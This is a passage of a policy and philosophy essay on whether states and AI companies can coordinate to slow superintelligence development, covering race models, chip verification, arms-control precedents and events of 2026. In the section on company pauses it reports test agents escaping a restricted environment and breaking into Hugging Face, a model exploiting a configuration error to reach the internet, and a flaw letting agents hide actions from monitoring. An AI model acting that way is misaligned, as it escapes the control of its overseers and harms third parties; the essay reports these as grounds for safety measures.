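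In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that even advocates of racing should see the race as a trust dilemma, which is another name for the assurance game. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival has reason to attack the project before it is finished, a state that loses control of the system faces something stronger than any army, and whoever does control it could overpower democracy at home. This is a good reply to someone who accepts the military premise, but it does not apply to a government that expects only a steady economic lead. Such a government might race without fearing any of these dangers.

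### Race models since 2016

Most later papers start from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

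Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader has a lead of L and a safety level of s. The follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − L, which would make its expected payoff just below s − L too. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower will therefore stay behind as long as s is no more than L/e, so the leader's best choice is to set s at L/e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity cuts that chance to 20%.

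Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can make disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They were surprised to find that disaster also becomes more likely as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is barely ahead has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. In their model, though, even extinction is no worse for a team than losing under maximum enmity. Each team also chooses only once and cannot react to the others.

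In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when a state would want to accelerate. The first state to build AGI gets A and the other gets B, and if either accelerates, both bear an expected cost c. A state that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a probability x, below one half, of being first. Accelerating alone therefore raises a state's expected payoff, before subtracting c, by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is greater than c, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, they are in an assurance game. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the dividing line is c = 1.6.

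In a second version, the states choose again every round until AGI arrives, and earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Each can threaten to accelerate forever if the other does so once. Cooperation is easier when AGI is probably many rounds away and when steady development brings high returns. As AGI gets closer, the threat deters less, because few rounds remain in which to carry it out. If this is right, states that want an agreement should negotiate early.

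*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) revises the 2016 model by allowing a catastrophe to do more harm than winning does good. Each of two states either pauses, which is perfectly safe, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. Four situations are possible: both states pause whatever the other does; both race; they are in an assurance game, where each prefers to pause if the other does; or the leader pauses and the laggard takes the opportunity to race.

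Their formulas give thresholds for two equally capable states in a winner-take-all race with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Mutual pausing is stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Once it is about 8.9 times as bad, pausing is best even if the other state races. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that isn't sure a sprint would succeed has less reason to sprint. Anyone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as a safe win is good would pause in all these cases.

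That conclusion depends heavily on the 15%, which Roussel and colleagues based on surveys of AI researchers. In their model, a racer's gain in speed is also proportional to the safety it gives up, so no state can gain much speed at little risk, though an optimistic government would expect to. They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, but their evidence is mostly from 2023 and 2024 and includes President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. One co-author, Anthony Aguirre, heads the institute behind the Statement on Superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

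The most thorough model of gradual development is from Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Once the more advanced firm is ahead of the safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time, and usually becomes more likely as the distance grows. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger from a race as a single hazard rate, and the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

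- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth both firms get from racing together outweighs the danger, and they cannot keep to the pace of safety research.
- Between this and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping pace are both stable. This is the assurance game again, and one firm cannot bring about the better outcome just by slowing down.
- Above (1 − g)α, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so a permanent race is no longer stable.

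In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1, and a hazard of 0.9 falls between them, so both outcomes are possible. The firms care only about profit, not the harm to everyone else, which makes the result more striking. Fudenberg and Koh think the result might also apply to the United States and China.

Fudenberg and Koh also study what happens when firms can hide their newest models. A firm that cheats then builds up a lead before its rival notices, and the longer the delay, the harder it is to keep the agreement, unless the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 finding that information is dangerous is about knowing how capable a rival is before making a single choice, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch what a rival does and respond. An inspection regime reveals both kinds of information, so it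 could reassure a state that fears cheating but frighten one that discovers how small its lead is.

Some models are less favorable to cooperation. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe harms everyone equally, so it cancels out when a player compares its options, and a higher risk does not deter anyone. This seems correct for a player deciding whether to deploy first or second, since the catastrophe threatens it either way, but it does not follow for a player who could help ensure that nobody deploys. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone always loses by this measure, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma. The formula omits catastrophe, so no level of risk could change that result. By contrast, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path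 to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that cooperation becomes possible once the game includes a cumulative risk of catastrophe.

### What inspectors could check

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) shows why the speed of detection matters in an agreement backed by chips that can enforce rules on their own use. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, and a catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose winning a race is worth 2, losing is worth 0, and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the cheater has more than a 56% chance of winning. If the rival detects the breach at once, the cheater's chance is about 50%, and cheating is a mistake. If the cheater can build a lead that raises its chance to 80%, cheating is worth an expected 1.44 and the agreement collapses.

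The three main ways to detect cheating are to count chips, inspect data centres, and require developers to report large training runs. Chips are the easiest to track because so few firms make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the supply chain are each controlled by one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear suppliers restrict has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He proposes a registry with a unique number for every advanced chip, and random audits to check that the chips are where their owners say they are.

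Counting chips doesn't show what they are computing. Belfield describes a proposal to send a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips, because a chip busy with a secret training run can't answer in time. The auditor learns whether the chip was free but nothing about the owner's work, which matters to companies and armies with secrets to protect.

The lower a treaty sets its limit, the harder the search. Nvidia's H100 chip can sustain very roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second during training. At that speed, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the level at which Belfield says governments had begun to apply extra scrutiny, would take about 29,000 chips 100 days and draw around 40 megawatts. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow, would take about 290 chips in the same time, few enough to fit in an ordinary industrial building. Their stricter limit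 gives more protection against dangerous models but relies much more on knowing where every chip went.

Today's verification methods are probably adequate only for the larger training runs. Satellite images and electricity use can reveal a very big data centre, and sales records give a rough count of new chips, though they miss smuggled ones. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent approaches, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. They conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the necessary technologies still need to be built or tested against determined cheats. Abraham and colleagues think that even states with good reason to cooperate won't do so without such methods. Katzke and Futerman are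 more hopeful, because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. That was doubtful even when they wrote, since the companies trying to build superintelligence also sell chatbots and use similar chips for both.

### An agency that controls access to chips

Belfield's own design borrows from the nuclear regime, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects reactors and the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits who may have weapons. The design starts with national law. A developer would notify its government before a very large training run, and later would have to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as the builder of a nuclear plant does. Auditors would check how the largest data centres use their chips. Regulators could eventually refuse permission to train or release a model.

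An International AI Agency would then check that each country's rules met a common standard and help share the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to join, because only those the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Finally, the United States and its allies would pool their largest training runs in one public-private project. Belfield expects all this to take years or decades.

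The incentive would work well on countries that must buy their chips from the United States and its partners. It would work less well on China, which already faces American export controls and is building its own chip industry. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of the joint project, and until then China might well see the project as its rival's effort to win the race. His plan would do more to keep a third or fourth country out of the race than to stop the United States and China. The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would start with those two, if they were willing.

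### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a state as a single player who commands its companies. In the United States, private companies do most of the racing, and the law can discourage them from stopping together. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that an agreement between laboratories to pause could look like competitors restricting output, which antitrust law may forbid. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution may deter them. He proposes legal protection for safety agreements. A government could also order all its companies to slow down, which would solve the coordination problem among them but not the one with foreign rivals.

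The models also leave out domestic politics, including voters. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president faces an election every four years and may prefer a visible lead now to a safer world later. But voters could also help states hold back, which supporters of the impossibility objection may not expect. In an assurance game, a state needs evidence that its rival will hold back. A public vote or a law that is hard to reverse could provide some, because a government that broke its word would have to answer for it at home. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same vote would only show the rival that it could race unopposed.

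Trust is also harder to sustain among many states. If a state is 94% sure that a single rival will comply, the agreement in the 5% example just holds. If it has five rivals and is independently 94% sure of each, it is only 73% sure that all of them will comply. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain, although a small country with a few hundred chips might not matter if a serious race needs tens of thousands.

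Algorithmic progress could change that number. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>24</sup> in less than five years. Belfield recognizes that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken his scheme. A treaty that restricts computing power would have to lower its limit as methods improved, and inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips.

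## The historical and present record: technologies that states and companies have held back

Governments negotiated limits on nuclear and biological weapons throughout the Cold War, though they distrusted one another at least as much as Washington and Beijing do now. We can use this record to test the claim that states cannot coordinate. The table lists three treaties and one refusal to negotiate, with the time from each treaty's first serious proposal to its entry into force.

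| Case | Terms | Time | Who stayed out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | 9 years | France, China | The original parties kept it but tested underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Five states keep nuclear weapons and promise to negotiate disarmament, and the others renounce them | 12 years | India, Israel, Pakistan; North Korea left in 2003 | Nine states have the weapons today |
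| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No developing, producing or stockpiling of biological weapons | 7 years | Israel and a few others | The Soviet Union broke it in secret |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | None | – | – | The United States tested one in 1952, the Soviet Union in 1953 |

### Three treaties and a bomb

In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen-bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a halt to testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks in 1958 and stopped testing during them, until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. The main obstacle was underground tests, which instruments abroad could not always tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered three. After the Cuban missile crisis the governments left underground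 tests out of the treaty, and their negotiators finished the text in less than two weeks.

The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere held because countries can detect such explosions from far away. The parties also gave up little, since they could still test underground, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The treaty removed most of the fallout but did not slow the arms race. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if it stopped companies from releasing dangerous models but let them keep building and using them internally.

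The Non-Proliferation Treaty did more to limit nuclear weapons themselves. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them within about a decade, and the number has never come close. American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany probably explain part of this. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member of the treaty, and inspectors uncovered it only after the Gulf War of 1991. The treaty also restrained states without nuclear weapons much more than those that had them, and the world's arsenal grew from roughly 40,000 warheads in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986. With AI, the leading countries are the ones that would have to hold back, so the treaty is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests.

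Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty banned them, partly because his advisers thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal. The 1972 convention banning the weapons included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine maker and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government admitted the programme only in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, partly to protect its drug companies' secrets.

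This is the worst precedent for anyone who hopes to restrain AI by treaty, because a military programme was hidden inside an industry that also made useful products. But the breach did not lead to an arms race. The United States suspected cheating for years but never restarted its own offensive programme, because it did not need one.

In the autumn of 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, American officials were debating whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb. At a meeting of the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, all eight members present opposed doing so. Six thought nobody should ever build one. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed inviting other nations to promise not to develop it. They thought such a promise could work without inspectors,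 because an enemy would have to test the bomb and the test would be detectable.

Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950. According to David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the final meeting lasted seven minutes, and the president asked whether the Russians could do it. Nobody put Fermi and Rabi's proposal to Moscow. This is the clearest example of the race argument winning, but it does not show that an agreement was impossible, because no government tried to get one. Andrei Sakharov, who was already working on the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or stupidity and gone ahead. He was in a good position to judge, but he was describing a unilateral halt more than a mutual pledge that the Americans could verify.

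The debate was also secret. The American public, who would share the risk of thermonuclear war with everyone else, learned of the question only shortly before the decision.

### What a list of successes leaves out

Many agreements to restrict a technology have failed, though advocates of an AI treaty usually cite those that worked. In 1899 the European powers promised not to use shells that spread poison gas. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, and both sides then fired gas shells for the rest of the war. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) explains that states seldom agree to limits, even when both would gain, because inspections thorough enough to catch a cheat often reveal enough to help an attacker. A state may therefore prefer an expensive arms race to being inspected.

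In the successful cases, states gave up little by holding back. The parties to the 1963 test ban could move their tests underground. Most of the states that renounced nuclear weapons had little prospect of building them, and Nixon gave up a weapon he did not want. A government that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage would give up much more by holding back.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons because private companies build the most advanced systems and sell them to hundreds of millions of people, whereas governments owned the bombs they negotiated about. Garrison Lovely asks readers of Obsolete to imagine that an entrepreneur had developed nuclear weapons first and was merely open to governments having a say. He notes that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI sat at the same table as the leaders of the G7 countries in June 2026. A president could have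 stopped the hydrogen bomb by cancelling a programme, but stopping AI would require a law and would destroy some of the country's most valuable firms.

The civilian value of AI also makes cheating harder to define. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian forms look alike and it is used throughout the economy. Nuclear weapons are much easier to control on both counts, since few firms need highly enriched uranium.

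The Montreal Protocol did restrain a profitable civilian product, the chlorofluorocarbons that private companies made for refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Governments signed it in September 1987, after British scientists reported in 1985 that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically. It came into force in January 1989, and every country has since joined. When factories in eastern China started making a banned gas again in the 2010s, monitoring stations detected it in the air, and emissions fell once the findings were public. So private ownership and civilian value do not by themselves rule out a worldwide ban. But the makers of chlorofluorocarbons expected to sell substitutes, and no country feared that a rival could dominate it by continuing to make them. Less capable AI systems could perhaps serve as the substitute, if buyers were content with them.

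### Restraint without treaties

People also hold technologies back without treaties. In 2022, when most people worried about AI thought that slowing it down was hopeless, Grace objected that the world "barely pursues any technologies". She listed several that she guessed were valuable but that concerns about safety or ethics had slowed, including nuclear power, fracking, recreational drugs and much medical research. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium that kills some 500,000 people a year worldwide. Other technologies arrive slowly even though nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

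Grace's list is evidence against the claim that economic pressure makes every useful technology inevitable. It is weaker evidence about a race, because a country that delays a vaccine does not fear being conquered by a rival that has it. Most of her examples are also delays, and penicillin, for instance, did eventually become available. But a delay may be enough for safety researchers, and Grace was arguing for slowing AI down, not for abandoning it.

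She also points out that countries with quite different cultures have often converged on similar caution without any treaty. She reverses the usual argument about China, reasoning that if only the fear of China racing ahead keeps the United States from regulating AI, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

One of her examples comes from a real race. Around 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues persuaded scientists outside Germany to stop publishing research on nuclear fission, so that German physicists could not use it. They restrained only publication, and their own government went on to build a bomb. The silence probably slowed the German work, but it also had an unintended effect. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that the articles had stopped, concluded that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him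 to do the same.

### Promises and pauses at the AI companies

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which later published the Statement on Superintelligence, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, among them Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who had registered his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks earlier. No pause followed, as *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) notes. The heads of the leading laboratories had not signed, no government took up the idea, and nobody would have been able to check whether a company had stopped. The letter's failure is therefore weak evidence about what an agreement with checks and penalties could achieve.

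That year Anthropic also promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This supports the race argument, because the laboratory that had talked most about safety decided that stopping alone would put it at too great a disadvantage. But it is evidence about unilateral promises. A company that refuses to stop while others continue might be glad to stop if they all did.

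Five months later a rival did pause. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI took about a week to notice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, by 杨 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, adds that the pause on its next model, Astra, had lasted over two weeks and that its largest training run was still on hold. Altman attributed the decision to several findings, rather than a single incident, that models were misbehaving to varying degrees while their abilities grew faster than researchers expected. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, admitted that the company had tools that could have detected the agents' intentions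 but had not used them in the July test because it underestimated the system.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). In September another research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. They found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet, which the company then repaired. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, and they had not verified OpenAI's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes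 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

These pauses disprove the claim that no company will stop while its rivals continue. OpenAI stopped even though it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had strong commercial reasons to continue. But the pauses lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI alone decided when to end them. It was also responding to failures that had already happened, and waiting for a failure would be too late if that failure caused extinction.

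In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett had proposed a rule in 2023 that would also cover other developers. Under their scheme, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work, and the other developers are told and pause too. Work resumes once the developers understand the problem and have taken adequate precautions. OpenAI took the steps that apply to the developer itself, but no agreement obliged its competitors to pause as well.

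### Asking for the means to slow down

On 28 July 2026, while OpenAI was still investigating the break-in, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

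The 2023 letter asked for an immediate pause. The new letter asked only for the ability to slow down if it became necessary, which explains much of its support inside the companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi defends the narrower request by arguing that if governments and companies wait until they need to coordinate, it will be too late or they will have to use much worse methods.

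In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. He argued this was necessary because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and the Hugging Face agents had gone far beyond their task. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that laboratories in democratic countries agree on standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

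The second step needs help from governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that some useful coordination between companies is "legally challenging", as Felstead had also said of antitrust law. Amodei also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he wants tighter controls on the chips that China can buy. This makes the third step harder, because he is asking Beijing to join an agreement while denying it the means to compete. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he expects the third step to be considerably more difficult than the others. It also reports that Musk, who supported the essay, said research itself was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, which would be like a nuclear test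 ban that allows underground tests.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse and that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. But he objects to the proposal coming from Amodei, whose company is ahead in the race and about to sell shares, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the November follow-up, answers part of this by proposing principles for legislation. It also rejects the comparison of AI to a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster, because the people who build AI and the societies that govern it can change the odds. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a figure such as 10% as fixed. It does not address whether permission is needed, since the people in Häggström's taxi would still want a say if the driver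 were very skilful. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing towards superintelligence itself in order to set a good example on safety.

That month Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, warned that humanity might lose control of a superintelligence and urged the industry to leave its "default path". Common Dreams quotes the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, who pointed out that Wang never said that Meta would slow down or that the government should force it to.

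### What governments did in 2026

President Trump refused to slow down, answering Amodei's essay with "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). China's state-owned Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from AI governance. Both reactions fit the race argument, and the Chinese one is understandable given the chip controls.

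On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On 3 December officials met the companies to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The accord has no legal force and nothing in these terms limits what a company may build, though auditors may well find problems that would otherwise stay hidden.

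Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in late September that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue that would meet by November. At their meeting in China in November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the American treasury secretary described this agreement in a television interview, and neither side put it in a written statement. It is wider than the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi, which held that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also much easier to break unnoticed than a test ban, because nobody outside an army can see how its commanders reach decisions. At a summit in Shenzhen around the same time, Trump said that the United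 States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

The European Union has gone furthest in law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models itself, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. The Act's text does not confront the risk of extinction, as Druzin and colleagues wrote in 2025, but the code of practice that explains how companies can comply, published in July 2025, lists loss of control among the risks they must assess for the most capable models. The larger gap is that the Act mostly applies to what companies sell in Europe. A company could build a superintelligence in California, keep it off the European market, and avoid most of these rules.

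In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist. After the November elections, Sanders urged "the new Democratic majority" to pass such measures. Trump could veto them and has given every sign that he would.

### The argument from lack of time

Some people in the industry accept that democratic institutions ought to decide but say there is no time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei compares governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Congress can take several years to act, while Amodei thinks we are likely to get a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" if present trends last another year or two. In September, a CBS interviewer asked him whether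 he would give up the technology to the government. He said he was open to some kind of joint governance by democratic countries but that it "would be the work of years". He did not want a single government to have it, because a government could abuse it as easily as a company could.

The record supports him on speed. Each of the three treaties took at least seven years from the first proposal. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models more than five years later. Legislators had to add those rules after ChatGPT appeared. Technical limits also become outdated during such delays. A limit on computing power would have to fall by a factor of about 180 over five years, the length of the test-ban negotiations, to keep up with algorithmic progress at the rate Epoch AI estimated.

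But most of that delay was avoidable. The negotiators of 1963 needed less than two weeks once their governments wanted a treaty and had given up on banning underground tests. The Montreal Protocol took effect less than four years after the report of the ozone hole, with some earlier diplomacy to build on. Speed depended on political will, and often on a scare. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Peder Skjelbred examine whether accidents could create that will for an AI ban. They warn that an accident would have to be alarming enough to unite governments but not so grave that it is too late to act, and that a company can present a smaller one as a technical glitch. The Hugging Face break-in contributed to OpenAI's first pause and to Amodei's call for a slowdown, but it has so far produced no binding limit. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that anger over lost jobs would be a more reliable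 source of pressure, though their strategy involves letting people lose those jobs first.

The companies that say democracy is too slow also set the deadline, because they control the pace of development. Amodei wrote in September that he thinks slowing down could give safety research "an extra year or two." Added to the year or two he expected in June, that would give governments two to four years, about as long as the Montreal Protocol needed. If companies can slow down for safety research, they can also do it to give legislatures time to act.

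A single company can argue that it cannot hold back alone, and Anthropic's change of policy in February shows that it believes this. If the American companies held back together, with their government's permission, none could cite competition from the others as a reason to continue. They would still face competition from China. Most observers think Chinese laboratories are behind American ones, but estimates of the gap vary, and an American slowdown would shrink it.

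### Refusing, being unable, and giving permission

The impossibility objection has to show that governments cannot make a binding international agreement to hold back advanced AI, not only that they are unlikely to. No such agreement exists yet, and Trump has said that he will not make one, so one is unlikely soon. But this does not show that the two governments could not make one if they wanted to, just as Truman's decision did not show that Moscow would have refused an offer he never made.

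The word "cannot" is more accurate for other people. Denmark and individual voters have no means of stopping an American company, and Fermi and Rabi could only advise. Even willing governments cannot yet check everything they might want to promise, because many verification methods for AI still need to be built and tested.

The objection also confuses coordinating to hold a technology back with coordinating to authorize it. Holding a technology back requires agreement among the states able to build it, which may be few. Three governments were enough for the test ban to remove most of the world's fallout, and an AI agreement might need only two to start with. Authorizing a dangerous project on humanity's behalf requires someone entitled to consent for everyone at risk, including people in countries that could never build it. The treaties in the table are mainly about holding technologies back,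 and they provide much less evidence about whether the world could give permission.

Governments have tried to create bodies that could give such authorization. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity and license the rest. The Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was running, and the Soviet Union, which was building its own, refused the plan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty comes closer, since nearly every country has ratified a text that recognizes five nuclear powers. But the others accepted those arsenals in exchange for a promise of disarmament, and many think the five broke it. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear power has joined.

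The International Seabed Authority is probably the closest working example. Under the United Nations law of the sea, deep-seabed minerals are the "common heritage of mankind", and nobody may mine them without a contract from the authority, which has about 170 members. The members have been arguing for years about the rules for commercial mining. The United States never joined, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to speed up American permits to mine the same seabed.

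The companies' best claim to authorization is that an elected president has told them to press ahead, which a defender might say makes a global body unnecessary. The claim is weak because Congress has not voted on the matter, the 2024 election was not about the risk of extinction, and an American president has no authority to accept that risk for the other 95% of humanity.

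## Moral argument: whether an impossible condition permits or forbids

Suppose it is true, as the objectors claim, that neither the world's publics nor its governments can ever authorize a risk of extinction. We then need to specify exactly what developers have a duty to do before we can choose between the objection and the restraint reply.

### Two duties that sound alike

When critics say that companies must get humanity's consent before building superintelligence, they could mean that companies have a duty to obtain consent. If nobody can obtain it, this duty lapses under the principle that ought implies can, which philosophers usually trace to Kant. A witness in a coma, for example, does nothing wrong by failing to appear in court. But the critics could also mean that companies have a duty not to build without consent. Any company can fulfil that duty by not building, even if consent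 is impossible to obtain, so the principle does not release companies from it.

Duties of this kind are common. A blind man cannot get a driving licence, but he still may not drive without one. A museum that has lost contact with the owner of a borrowed painting still may not sell it without the owner's consent.

The restraint reply, set out in full, goes like this:

1. Nobody may impose a grave risk on people without their authorization.
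2. Nobody can obtain authorization for the risk from superintelligence.
3. So anyone who builds superintelligence imposes that risk without authorization.
4. So nobody may build it.
5. Everyone is able not to build it, so the principle that ought implies can releases nobody.

One can meet the duty either by not building or by obtaining consent. If consent is impossible, not building is the only way to comply. The impossibility of consent therefore removes the only exception to the prohibition, though the objectors expected it to lift the prohibition.

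I think this defeats the objection in its original form, because developers can meet the critics' demand. It does not show that the critics' first step is true. An objector could accept the logic but claim that the first step has an exception for cases where nobody can consent. That is a moral claim, and its plausibility depends on why we care about consent. One reason is that people usually know their own interests best. When we cannot ask them, it makes sense for someone else to act in their interest, which is partly why doctors treat unconscious patients. Another reason is that people have authority over what happens to them, even when they judge badly. On this view, nobody else gains that authority just because we cannot reach the person who has it.

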